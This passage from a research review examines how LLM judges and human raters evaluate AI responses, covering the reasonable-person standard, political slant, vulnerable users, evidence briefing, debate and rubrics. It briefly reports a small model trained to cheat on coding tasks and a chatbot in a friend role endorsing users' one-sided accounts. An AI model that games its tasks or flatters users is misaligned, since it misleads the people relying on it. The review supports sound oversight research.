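On the first reading, the rating predicts what users would say, and it is wrong if they would say something else. On the second, a survey of users can't show that the rating is wrong, because most users may be making the same mistake. "Typical user" suggests the first reading, but "reasonable user" could mean either, so the judge has to choose.

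### The reasonable person in law

The ambiguity is much older than AI. Courts in the United States often compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes this standard as a goal for AI behaviour. Lawyers distinguish a standard, such as "do not drive too fast for the weather", from a rule, such as "do not drive above 25 miles per hour". A standard can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but it leaves more to the judgement of the person applying it.

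The reasonable person first appeared in an English case of 1837, *Vaughan v. Menlove*, about a man whose haystack caught fire after his neighbour had repeatedly warned him. The court compared him with "a man of ordinary prudence". Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, explains that courts originally tied this idea to what the community expected. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that some precautions are so important that people are at fault for omitting them even if everyone else omits them too. Rane also distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

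Ordinary people seem to combine the two ideas. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) describes how, in 2018, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked more than 200 people about quantities such as the number of weeks a building project is delayed. The amount people called reasonable tended to fall between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. If a judge combined the two ideas in the same way, it might give the response about the friend a 3, which is neither a prediction of the typical rating nor the rating the response deserves.

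### Do LLMs share people's idea of what is reasonable?

Arbel tested whether models follow lay judgements by repeating three published experiments with models in place of people, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a separate session, so a model couldn't make its answers consistent with earlier ones. In some sessions the model played a person with a stated age, income, politics and personality, and in others it had no persona. Arbel mainly checked whether changing the story moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

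In the first experiment, people read about accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution, and rated that person's negligence on a 21-point scale. The stories varied in how common the precaution was (10% or 90% of people took it) and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The table shows how many points each change added to the rating.

| Change in the story | People | LLMs with personas | LLMs without personas |
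|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common, not rare | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| Precaution is cheap, not expensive | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

Both people and models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost, which legal textbooks emphasize. Among models with personas, six of the seven showed this order, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel takes this as evidence that models have learned how ordinary people judge negligence. But how common the precaution was had about 4.5 times as much weight as cost in people's judgments, compared with 2.2 times for models with personas and 1.3 times for models without them. A judge prompt that doesn't assign a persona may therefore produce judgments closer to the textbook view.

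Arbel suggests that the original study may have been too small to detect people's sensitivity to cost, since that effect wasn't statistically significant. Sample size can't explain the whole difference between people and the models, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for people is 2.56 points, well below either figure for the models.

The second experiment shows that a judge can respond to the same features as people do and still reach the opposite verdict. A customer buys something he doesn't want in order to earn reward points, and the clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People said that the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that he had consented more to that purchase. The models reproduced this odd combination, but their ratings of consent were much lower. For the lie about points, people averaged 4.72 on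 a seven-point scale and the models averaged 2.42. The midpoint is 4, so people leaned towards saying that the customer had consented and the models leaned towards saying that he hadn't.

The third experiment involved a hidden fee in a contract. All eight models rated the fee as more likely to be enforceable than fair, as people had. Lawyers in the original study ranked these qualities in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether the models' ratings are closer to those of ordinary consumers or lawyers. Arbel also compared the size of the ratings and found the models' ratings closer to those of consumers.

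The human results were already published when Arbel ran these tests, so a model could have learned them from the original papers during training and used them in its answers. Separate sessions don't prevent this, though they do stop the model from coordinating its answers.

Patel and colleagues ran a broader comparison using 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. They asked 26 models released in 2024 and 2025, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of about 250 people. Another 250 people gave the ideal quantity instead, but the main statistical tests compared the models only with the "reasonable" group. The table gives some of the largest and most politically interesting differences between the medians.

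| Quantity | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

A ninefold difference on detention is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the models generally tracked human judgements and that no average was "wildly divergent". The distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, though many differences were modest. The significance tests treated about 500 answers per question as independent when they came from only 26 models, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

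The researchers describe the models' answers as more favourable to governments and corporations than people's, but some of the answers may instead be legal rules that the models remembered. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final removal order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, which is the answer nearly every model gave. The instructions asked for a "legally reasonable" quantity, so a model might sensibly have given the legal limit. People's answers about landlords varied much more, so running one judge many times won't recover the range of opinion among users.

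The models' answers were also slightly more similar to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with degrees. The largest gap was for education, with similarity scores of 0.706 for people with degrees and 0.687 for people without. People in different groups gave significantly different answers to only three questions. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Arbel asked about the quality of AI responses, so a model that does well on their questions might still misjudge what users think of a chatbot.

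### A definition inside a judge prompt

A developer can remove some of the ambiguity by defining "reasonable" in the judge prompt, but the definition introduces its own values. *Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) describes a reasonable person as someone who acts with "ordinary prudence", follows the law, avoids negligence and considers the safety of others. The judge labels each response "reasonable", "neutral" or "unreasonable", and responses that suggest illegal acts count as "unreasonable".

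This definition mixes the two readings. "Ordinary prudence" suggests what most people do, but most people don't always follow the law. Suppose an AI tells a user that it is fine to cross an empty road against the signal. Most users would probably accept that response, but the judge would have grounds to call it unreasonable where that is illegal. The definition also leaves out accuracy, kindness and usefulness. The response about the friend breaks no law and puts nobody in obvious danger, so the judge could call it reasonable.

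Kolář compared this prompt with three others, based on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, an extended version of those laws, and the question "What would Jesus do?" Kolář trained a small language model to cheat on coding tasks, which can make a model behave badly in other ways too. During training, a frozen copy of the model judged its responses using one of the four prompts, and the model was steered away from responses the copy rejected. The choice of prompt made a negligible difference to how well the model behaved afterwards.

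That result doesn't show that the prompts produce the same ratings. All four could push training in the same direction by leading the judge to reject a few flagrantly harmful responses, even if its ratings of many borderline ones differed from prompt to prompt.

A direct test would change only whose verdict the judge prompt requests: a reasonable user's, a typical user's, a careful user's or the model's own. Researchers could then compare each set of ratings with a survey of real users. If "reasonable" and "typical" gave the same ratings but "careful" gave lower ones, the judge would seem to take "reasonable" to mean what most people would say. A limited search found no such study, so the effect of the words "reasonable user" is unknown, though strict, lenient and demographic personas have had measurable effects.

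### Users as judges of political slant

A developer can ask users directly instead of asking a model to imagine them. The case for doing so is strong when the quality being rated, such as political slant, depends on how readers perceive a response. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall argues that without better ways to measure slant, technology executives are left to decide which way their models lean.

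LLM judges are a doubtful substitute here. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content.

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer collected 24 models' responses to 30 political questions and asked Americans to compare the slant of the responses in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Respondents saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw nearly every model's response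 as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The researchers also told models to be neutral. The new responses expressed more ambivalence, users saw them as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that their results come from people labelling facts as partisan, because most of the topics involved trade-offs between values and because members of both parties saw a slant. They still caution that perceived slant is only one of several things a developer might want to measure.

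Agreement between Democrats and Republicans that a response is slanted doesn't show that it is inaccurate. Both might call the statement "human activity is the main cause of recent global warming" left-leaning because Democrats say it more often, yet it is true. Training a model to avoid every response that users see as slanted could make it vague about such facts. The ratings also reflect where American respondents in this study placed the political centre, and people in another country might place it elsewhere.

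### What lay raters miss in emotional support

Users can also overlook something that matters to them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied responses to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. It distinguished between soothing the user, offering another way of seeing the situation, and endorsing the user's own account of what happened and who is to blame. "I'm sorry, that hurts" is soothing, while "She clearly doesn't value your time" is endorsement.

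GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, responded to 2,991 posts under three conditions: as a close friend, as a licensed therapist and with no role. Both roles made its responses more soothing. Compared with the model without a role, the friend endorsed the user's account more often and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist did the opposite.

Chi and colleagues then had 94 American adults rate 90 of the responses, with about three raters per response. Two annotators with clinical training also rated 60 of them. In 30 instances, both trained annotators marked a form of endorsement as present, and the majority of lay raters noticed it in 18 (60%). When both annotators marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters found the three kinds of response about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4.

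If these findings hold more widely, typical users in a survey would often approve of the response about the friend without recognising that it had taken sides. But the detection rate is based on only 30 instances, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%. Lay raters also missed a third of the cases where a response offered another way of seeing the situation, so endorsement may not be unusually hard to spot.

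The trained annotators also had trouble with endorsement. Their weighted kappa with each other was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41. This makes the two groups look less different, but it doesn't mean that one lay rater is as good as one expert, because averaging removes some noise.

The similar helpfulness scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Overall, the friend endorsed the user's interpretation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, so even raters who noticed and disliked every endorsement might have given the two roles similar averages. Agreement can be the right response when someone has treated the user badly, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Their lay raters also read about other people's problems. People seeking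 support for themselves might be less likely to notice endorsement, since earlier studies found that users often prefer responses that agree with them.

### Advice that is safe for some users

Even a perfect prediction of the typical user's verdict can hide harm to users who aren't typical. Suppose someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and an AI recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. That advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

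*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) uses this example to introduce a test of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with one of these profiles. The table averages the reported scores across the three models.

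| User described to the judge | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Responses that the judge rated as safe for a generic user were "somewhat unsafe" for the most vulnerable users. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that a judge without a user profile rates for an implicit "average user".

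Weighting the average by each group's share of users wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users have low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high. The average safety score for health advice would be 0.7 × 5.3 + 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 4.8. If the pass mark were 4, the chatbot would pass despite giving unsafe advice to a tenth of its users.

The chatbots in this test saw only the question, so a low score doesn't mean they ignored facts about the user. In a second test, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. Choosing the facts professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those users said they would most likely mention, largely because the two lists were almost the same.

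Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts. A profile full of debts and illnesses might lower the judge's scores regardless of the response, much as unfavourable cues lowered scores in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. To test this, experts could write advice suited to each vulnerable user. If the judge still gave that advice low scores, it would be reacting to the profile rather than to any danger in the advice.

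US regulators faced a similar problem in advertising. Under a 1983 policy cited by Arbel, when a company targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the Federal Trade Commission considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. A judge prompt could likewise ask about a reasonable teenager recovering from anorexia. But almost anyone may use a general-purpose chatbot, whereas an advertiser chooses its audience, so the chatbot's developer has to decide which groups to test. Kempermann and colleagues recommend giving priority to highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations.

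## Does giving raters evidence make them less biased?

Evidence briefing means giving raters facts, sources, arguments or critiques relevant to a response before they rate it. It could help raters notice errors, such as those crowdworkers missed in confident responses in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. But the evidence often comes from an AI, which raters may trust too much.

Suppose an AI's response to the question about the Moon is "The Moon does not rotate." A developer could brief a rater in four ways:

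| Form | Example | Bias it could reduce | Bias it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Web pages about the Moon's rotation | Trust in a confident tone | Confirmation bias |
| AI critique | "This is wrong. The Moon turns once per orbit." | Leniency towards errors | Over-reliance on the critic |
| One-sided argument | An AI argues that the response is right | The rater's own mistaken belief | Anchoring on the AI's position |
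| Debate | One AI defends the response and another attacks it | Over-reliance on a single AI | Favouring the more persuasive side |

Confirmation bias means favouring information that fits what one already believes. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees, and over-reliance means accepting an AI's verdict even when it is wrong.

Most experiments on evidence briefing measure how often raters are right, not how much they favour length or style. Researchers can detect over-reliance on the AI by separating the cases where it was right from those where it was wrong. If an AI is right on 75 of 100 questions, a rater who accepts every answer scores 75% but misses all 25 errors.

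### Online research and confirmation bias

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people could catch an AI's errors by looking things up. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants went through three steps:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
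2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4, a list of six questions meant to help them check its answer. The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so neither group did better than someone would have by accepting all its answers.

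After the online research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. The guidance slightly reduced their trust in right answers but not in wrong ones.

A possible reason, judging by participants' explanations, is that many became more confident when they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. That can be sensible. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing against the answer should then be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81% sure.

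However, this person would also reject the wrong answers that research exposed, so their average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 0.7 × 81% = 57%. In the experiment, participants' confidence rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to what they found, or that the sources on these questions were unusually misleading.

For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

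Confidence rose after participants did the research, but all of them did it, so there was no comparison group that only thought about the question for longer. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods on questions with two answers. They say their results reveal little about AI-assisted oversight in general, and that expert raters or stronger methods might do better.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had more encouraging results: people who could question a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people were most accurate when they didn't question the chatbot at all. They suggest that people relied on their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. That strategy stops helping once the chatbot knows everything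 the person knows. Another explanation is that people asked the chatbot more about the questions they found hardest.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same paper, also describes an experiment with 192 participants. All of them could question GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for GPT-3.5 alone. The arguments had no significant effect on how much people's accuracy improved.

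The arguments made people defer less to GPT-3.5. The odds that people gave to its answer typically rose about threefold during the experiment if they had read the arguments, compared with about fivefold if they hadn't. People who had read the arguments were also more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

But the same people's probability estimates were worse overall. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better) was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Seeing a case for each side may have made people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

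### Attitudes to AI

Raters can have all the evidence in front of them and still accept an AI's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report, the rules for reading it and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures so that they could control the errors. The experiment tested how people check AI suggestions, so it doesn't show whether extra evidence helps them.

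Beck and colleagues had asked 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. These attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better at the task.

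The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. The accuracy scores covered seven figures, four of which were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. With four errors in seven figures, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast 78%.

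Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants also weren't noticeably more careful when the AI's first three figures were all wrong than when they were all correct. When participants had to supply the correct figure each time they rejected one, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and wrong.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Evidence helps raters less when they don't know how to interpret it, which was also a problem for the people researching law and surgery.

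### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of AI assistance for human raters. They asked people to check the accuracy of individual sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

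The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore focused on these difficult sentences, where human raters could help most.

Ten groups, each with about 72 raters, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, or none of it. Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement.

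The reason becomes clearer when the results are split by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right. When it was right, search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without, so they did no detectable harm. (The two unassisted figures don't quite fit the overall one. With the fact-checker right on 60.5% of sentences, they would average 67.4%, not 69.3%.)

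Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong. The harm roughly offset the benefit. The verdict was right for 60.5% of the sentences, so the 14.7-point gain on those added 8.9 points to overall accuracy. A loss of about 22 points on the remaining sentences would cancel that.

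Another group saw two versions of the output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This short debate neither helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right nor hurt when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it.

The evidence on AI critiques is also mixed. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out flaws in AI outputs. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

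Assistance became less useful as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence level lowered accuracy.

Practice may also explain part of the paper's best result. The researchers used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of raters otherwise. This was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. But the raters who saw quotations worked later, and some had already taken part in earlier rounds. Unassisted raters with more practice later reached 90.3%, so practice could account for about half of the two-point improvement.

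### Debate and prior beliefs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a rater decides which is right. Supporters hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people with strong opinions about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged whether factual claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

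Participants gave a first verdict, had three rounds of discussion with AI, and then gave a final verdict. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Participants could question the AIs, which had access to relevant sources. The table shows how often participants were right.

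| Prior beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit for people with mainstream views, 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy after a debate with that after a single adviser. About half of the 15.2 points comes from the adviser making people with mainstream views less accurate. The 4.7-point difference wasn't statistically significant, according to the main text, and neither was the difference between the two groups.

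Debate also made people less likely to abandon a correct answer. Those with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

An adviser that argues for a random side is a weak comparison, because an AI would normally give the answer it thinks is right. The paper's detailed results allow a rough estimate of how a better adviser would do. People were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who was right, and 37% after hearing one who was wrong. If q is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, then:

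accuracy = 84q + 37(1 − q)

Accuracy with an adviser reaches 70%, the same as after debate, when the adviser is right about 70% of the time (q ≈ 0.7). An adviser who was right more often would have made people more accurate than debate did, assuming they responded to it in the same way. GPT-4's answers in the research experiment by Recchia and colleagues were right 75% of the time. But a developer who uses raters to find an AI's mistakes cares most about the cases where the adviser is wrong, and people did very badly in those cases.

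Rahman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as the judge, with personas based on the participants' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

The personas made the judge more accurate but no more likely to agree with the people they described. After a debate, persona judges gave the same verdict as the human participant in 66.1% of cases, compared with 67.9% for judges without personas. Even if their errors were unrelated, a person who is right 70% of the time and a judge who is right 78% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases. It is unclear from the experiment why adding beliefs, including sceptical ones, improved accuracy.

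### Debate with people and LLM judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a broader test, with 507 people and several LLM judges, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the people started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

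Each participant chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single adviser, which again argued for the wrong answer half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be chance. A group that scores below 50% by guessing will tend to score closer to 50% when it guesses again. A separate group read a debate and then discussed it with others. It started at 52.0% and rose to 63.0%, and the discussion itself added nothing. That rise wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but a low starting point can't explain it.

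The comparison with the adviser is also uncertain. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the adviser group about 80, so a 95% confidence interval for the 9-point difference in final accuracy runs from about −6 to +24 points. A similar result from Rahman and colleagues makes this one more convincing.

These averages combine people with true and false general beliefs, so they don't show how much debate helped those who started out wrong. People who were less confident at first improved by about 4 points more than confident people, but this difference wasn't significant either.

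The results for LLM judges were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers didn't assign them any beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues call the judges "weaker" because they are less capable than the debater, but every judge in the table except Gemma was more accurate after the debate than the human participants were. These judges also had less room to improve, since most started above 84%.

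The researchers also told some LLM judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate strengthened the assigned belief in Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy with a false belief also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A judge that keeps a false belief may just be following its instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how debate affects an LLM's own mistaken beliefs.

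### Reference answers and highlighted evidence

When a question has a known answer, a developer can give it to the LLM judge. This helps most when the judge can't work out the answer alone, but Li and colleagues found that a reference answer can also anchor the judge's scores.

A judge given a reference answer still has to decide whether a differently worded or partly correct response matches it. If the reference is wrong, the judge may mark correct responses as wrong.

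Many questions have no single correct answer, but a judge may still need particular evidence to rate the responses. For example, in *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) studied whether an assistant properly uses what a user has said before. Suppose a user asks for online-only options, then later says they prefer a mix of online and in-person. An assistant that still offers only online options is using real but outdated information.

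The benchmark has 403 synthetic conversation histories, each with one appropriate response and one containing a deliberate error. The judge decides whether a response uses the history properly, neglects something relevant or uses something that shouldn't apply. The table shows how many of the errors four judges recognised when given the full history, the full history with the relevant parts highlighted, or only the relevant parts.

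| Judge | Full history | Highlighted | Relevant parts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 35.2% | 33.0% |

Highlighting the evidence helped by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. Judges did worse when shown only the evidence, flagging 24.0% of appropriate responses as errors, compared with 12.5% when they had the full history with highlights.

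The judges depended on the relevant evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed it from 50 of the histories, the share of appropriate responses that judges flagged rose by 55.2 percentage points. Removing the same amount of unrelated conversation raised that share by only 2.0 points. The judges therefore seem to have found the evidence without help but often misjudged how it should affect the response.

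The judges' explanations support this. When a response neglected a relevant preference, the judges said 26.6% of the time that it had used information that shouldn't apply. To justify this, they cited real parts of the history but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

On a shared sample of 100 histories, two human annotators each recognised 94.4% of the responses that neglected something relevant, compared with 63.9% for Kimi, the best of the four judges. But Kimi recognised 70.0% of the responses that used information that shouldn't apply, compared with 56.3% on average for the annotators.

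Liu and colleagues also asked judges to identify the relevant evidence before giving a verdict. The judges then recognised more errors but also wrongly flagged more responses that were appropriate, so the extra step made them stricter but no better at telling good responses from bad ones.

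## Do explicit standards reduce bias more than evidence does?

An explicit standard tells raters what a good response is, which evidence doesn't do. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Studies of evidence usually measure how often raters are right, while studies of standards usually measure how often they agree. Raters can agree more and still share a bias, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

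### What standards achieve

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews ways of grading open-ended legal answers, such as exam essays, and concludes that a task-specific rubric improves LLM judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else does. When LLM judges graded German criminal law answers without a rubric or sample solution, their grades had almost no correlation with human grades. On four US law school exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

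Human graders can also agree more closely when they use a rubric. In a German public law mock exam, the spread of grades was 5.25 points among graders without a marking scheme and 2.94 among graders with one.

The review includes a counterexample from JudgmentBench, in which lawyers judged legal documents written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices ranked the levels almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.91), but their rubric scores were only weakly related to the correct order (0.15). However, the researchers created the three levels by prompting a model, so the documents differed in every respect. Nagl points out that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which is what rubrics capture, and that the rubrics in this test had not been checked against graded answers.

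*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) tested how consistently raters apply a detailed rubric. Professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria, and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. Two experts and three LLM judges then checked which criteria two models' responses met on 101 of the tasks. The table shows their agreement.

| Rater | Cohen's kappa with experts |
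|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| Another expert | 0.589 |

Two of the three judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But everyone used the same criteria, so this agreement can't show whether the criteria or their weights were right. The criteria were also meant to be objective enough for most readers to agree on them, but a kappa of about 0.6 shows that raters still disagreed on some ratings.

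### When criteria conflict

A rubric can be clear about every criterion and still not determine which response is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two responses to someone asking how to get to a campus. Response A describes both walking and taking the bus, while response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | Weights favouring detail | Weights favouring concision |
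|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Score for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

If the rubric doesn't give weights, both results are consistent with it. When a judge declares a winner anyway, without stating the assumption that decided the matter, Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. They propose that a rubric supports a winner only if every weighting it allows gives the same one:

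A's lead = total weight of criteria only A meets − total weight of criteria only B meets

A leads by 0.40 with the first set of weights and trails by 0.40 with the second, so the rubric supports neither response. If B had met all four criteria, it would have won with any positive weights.

To see whether judges notice such conflicts, Pan and colleagues tested six open-weight models with reasoning switched off. They told the models which response had won on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to assess the responses themselves. They also told them to call a pair undetermined if each response won on at least one criterion, and not to choose the response that won on more. All six models were right on every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they wrongly picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time.

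The researchers then swapped the two responses and asked again. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response both times, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, even though the prompt had forbidden choosing by that rule. Models with reasoning switched on made only 2 such mistakes in 9,720 judgements.

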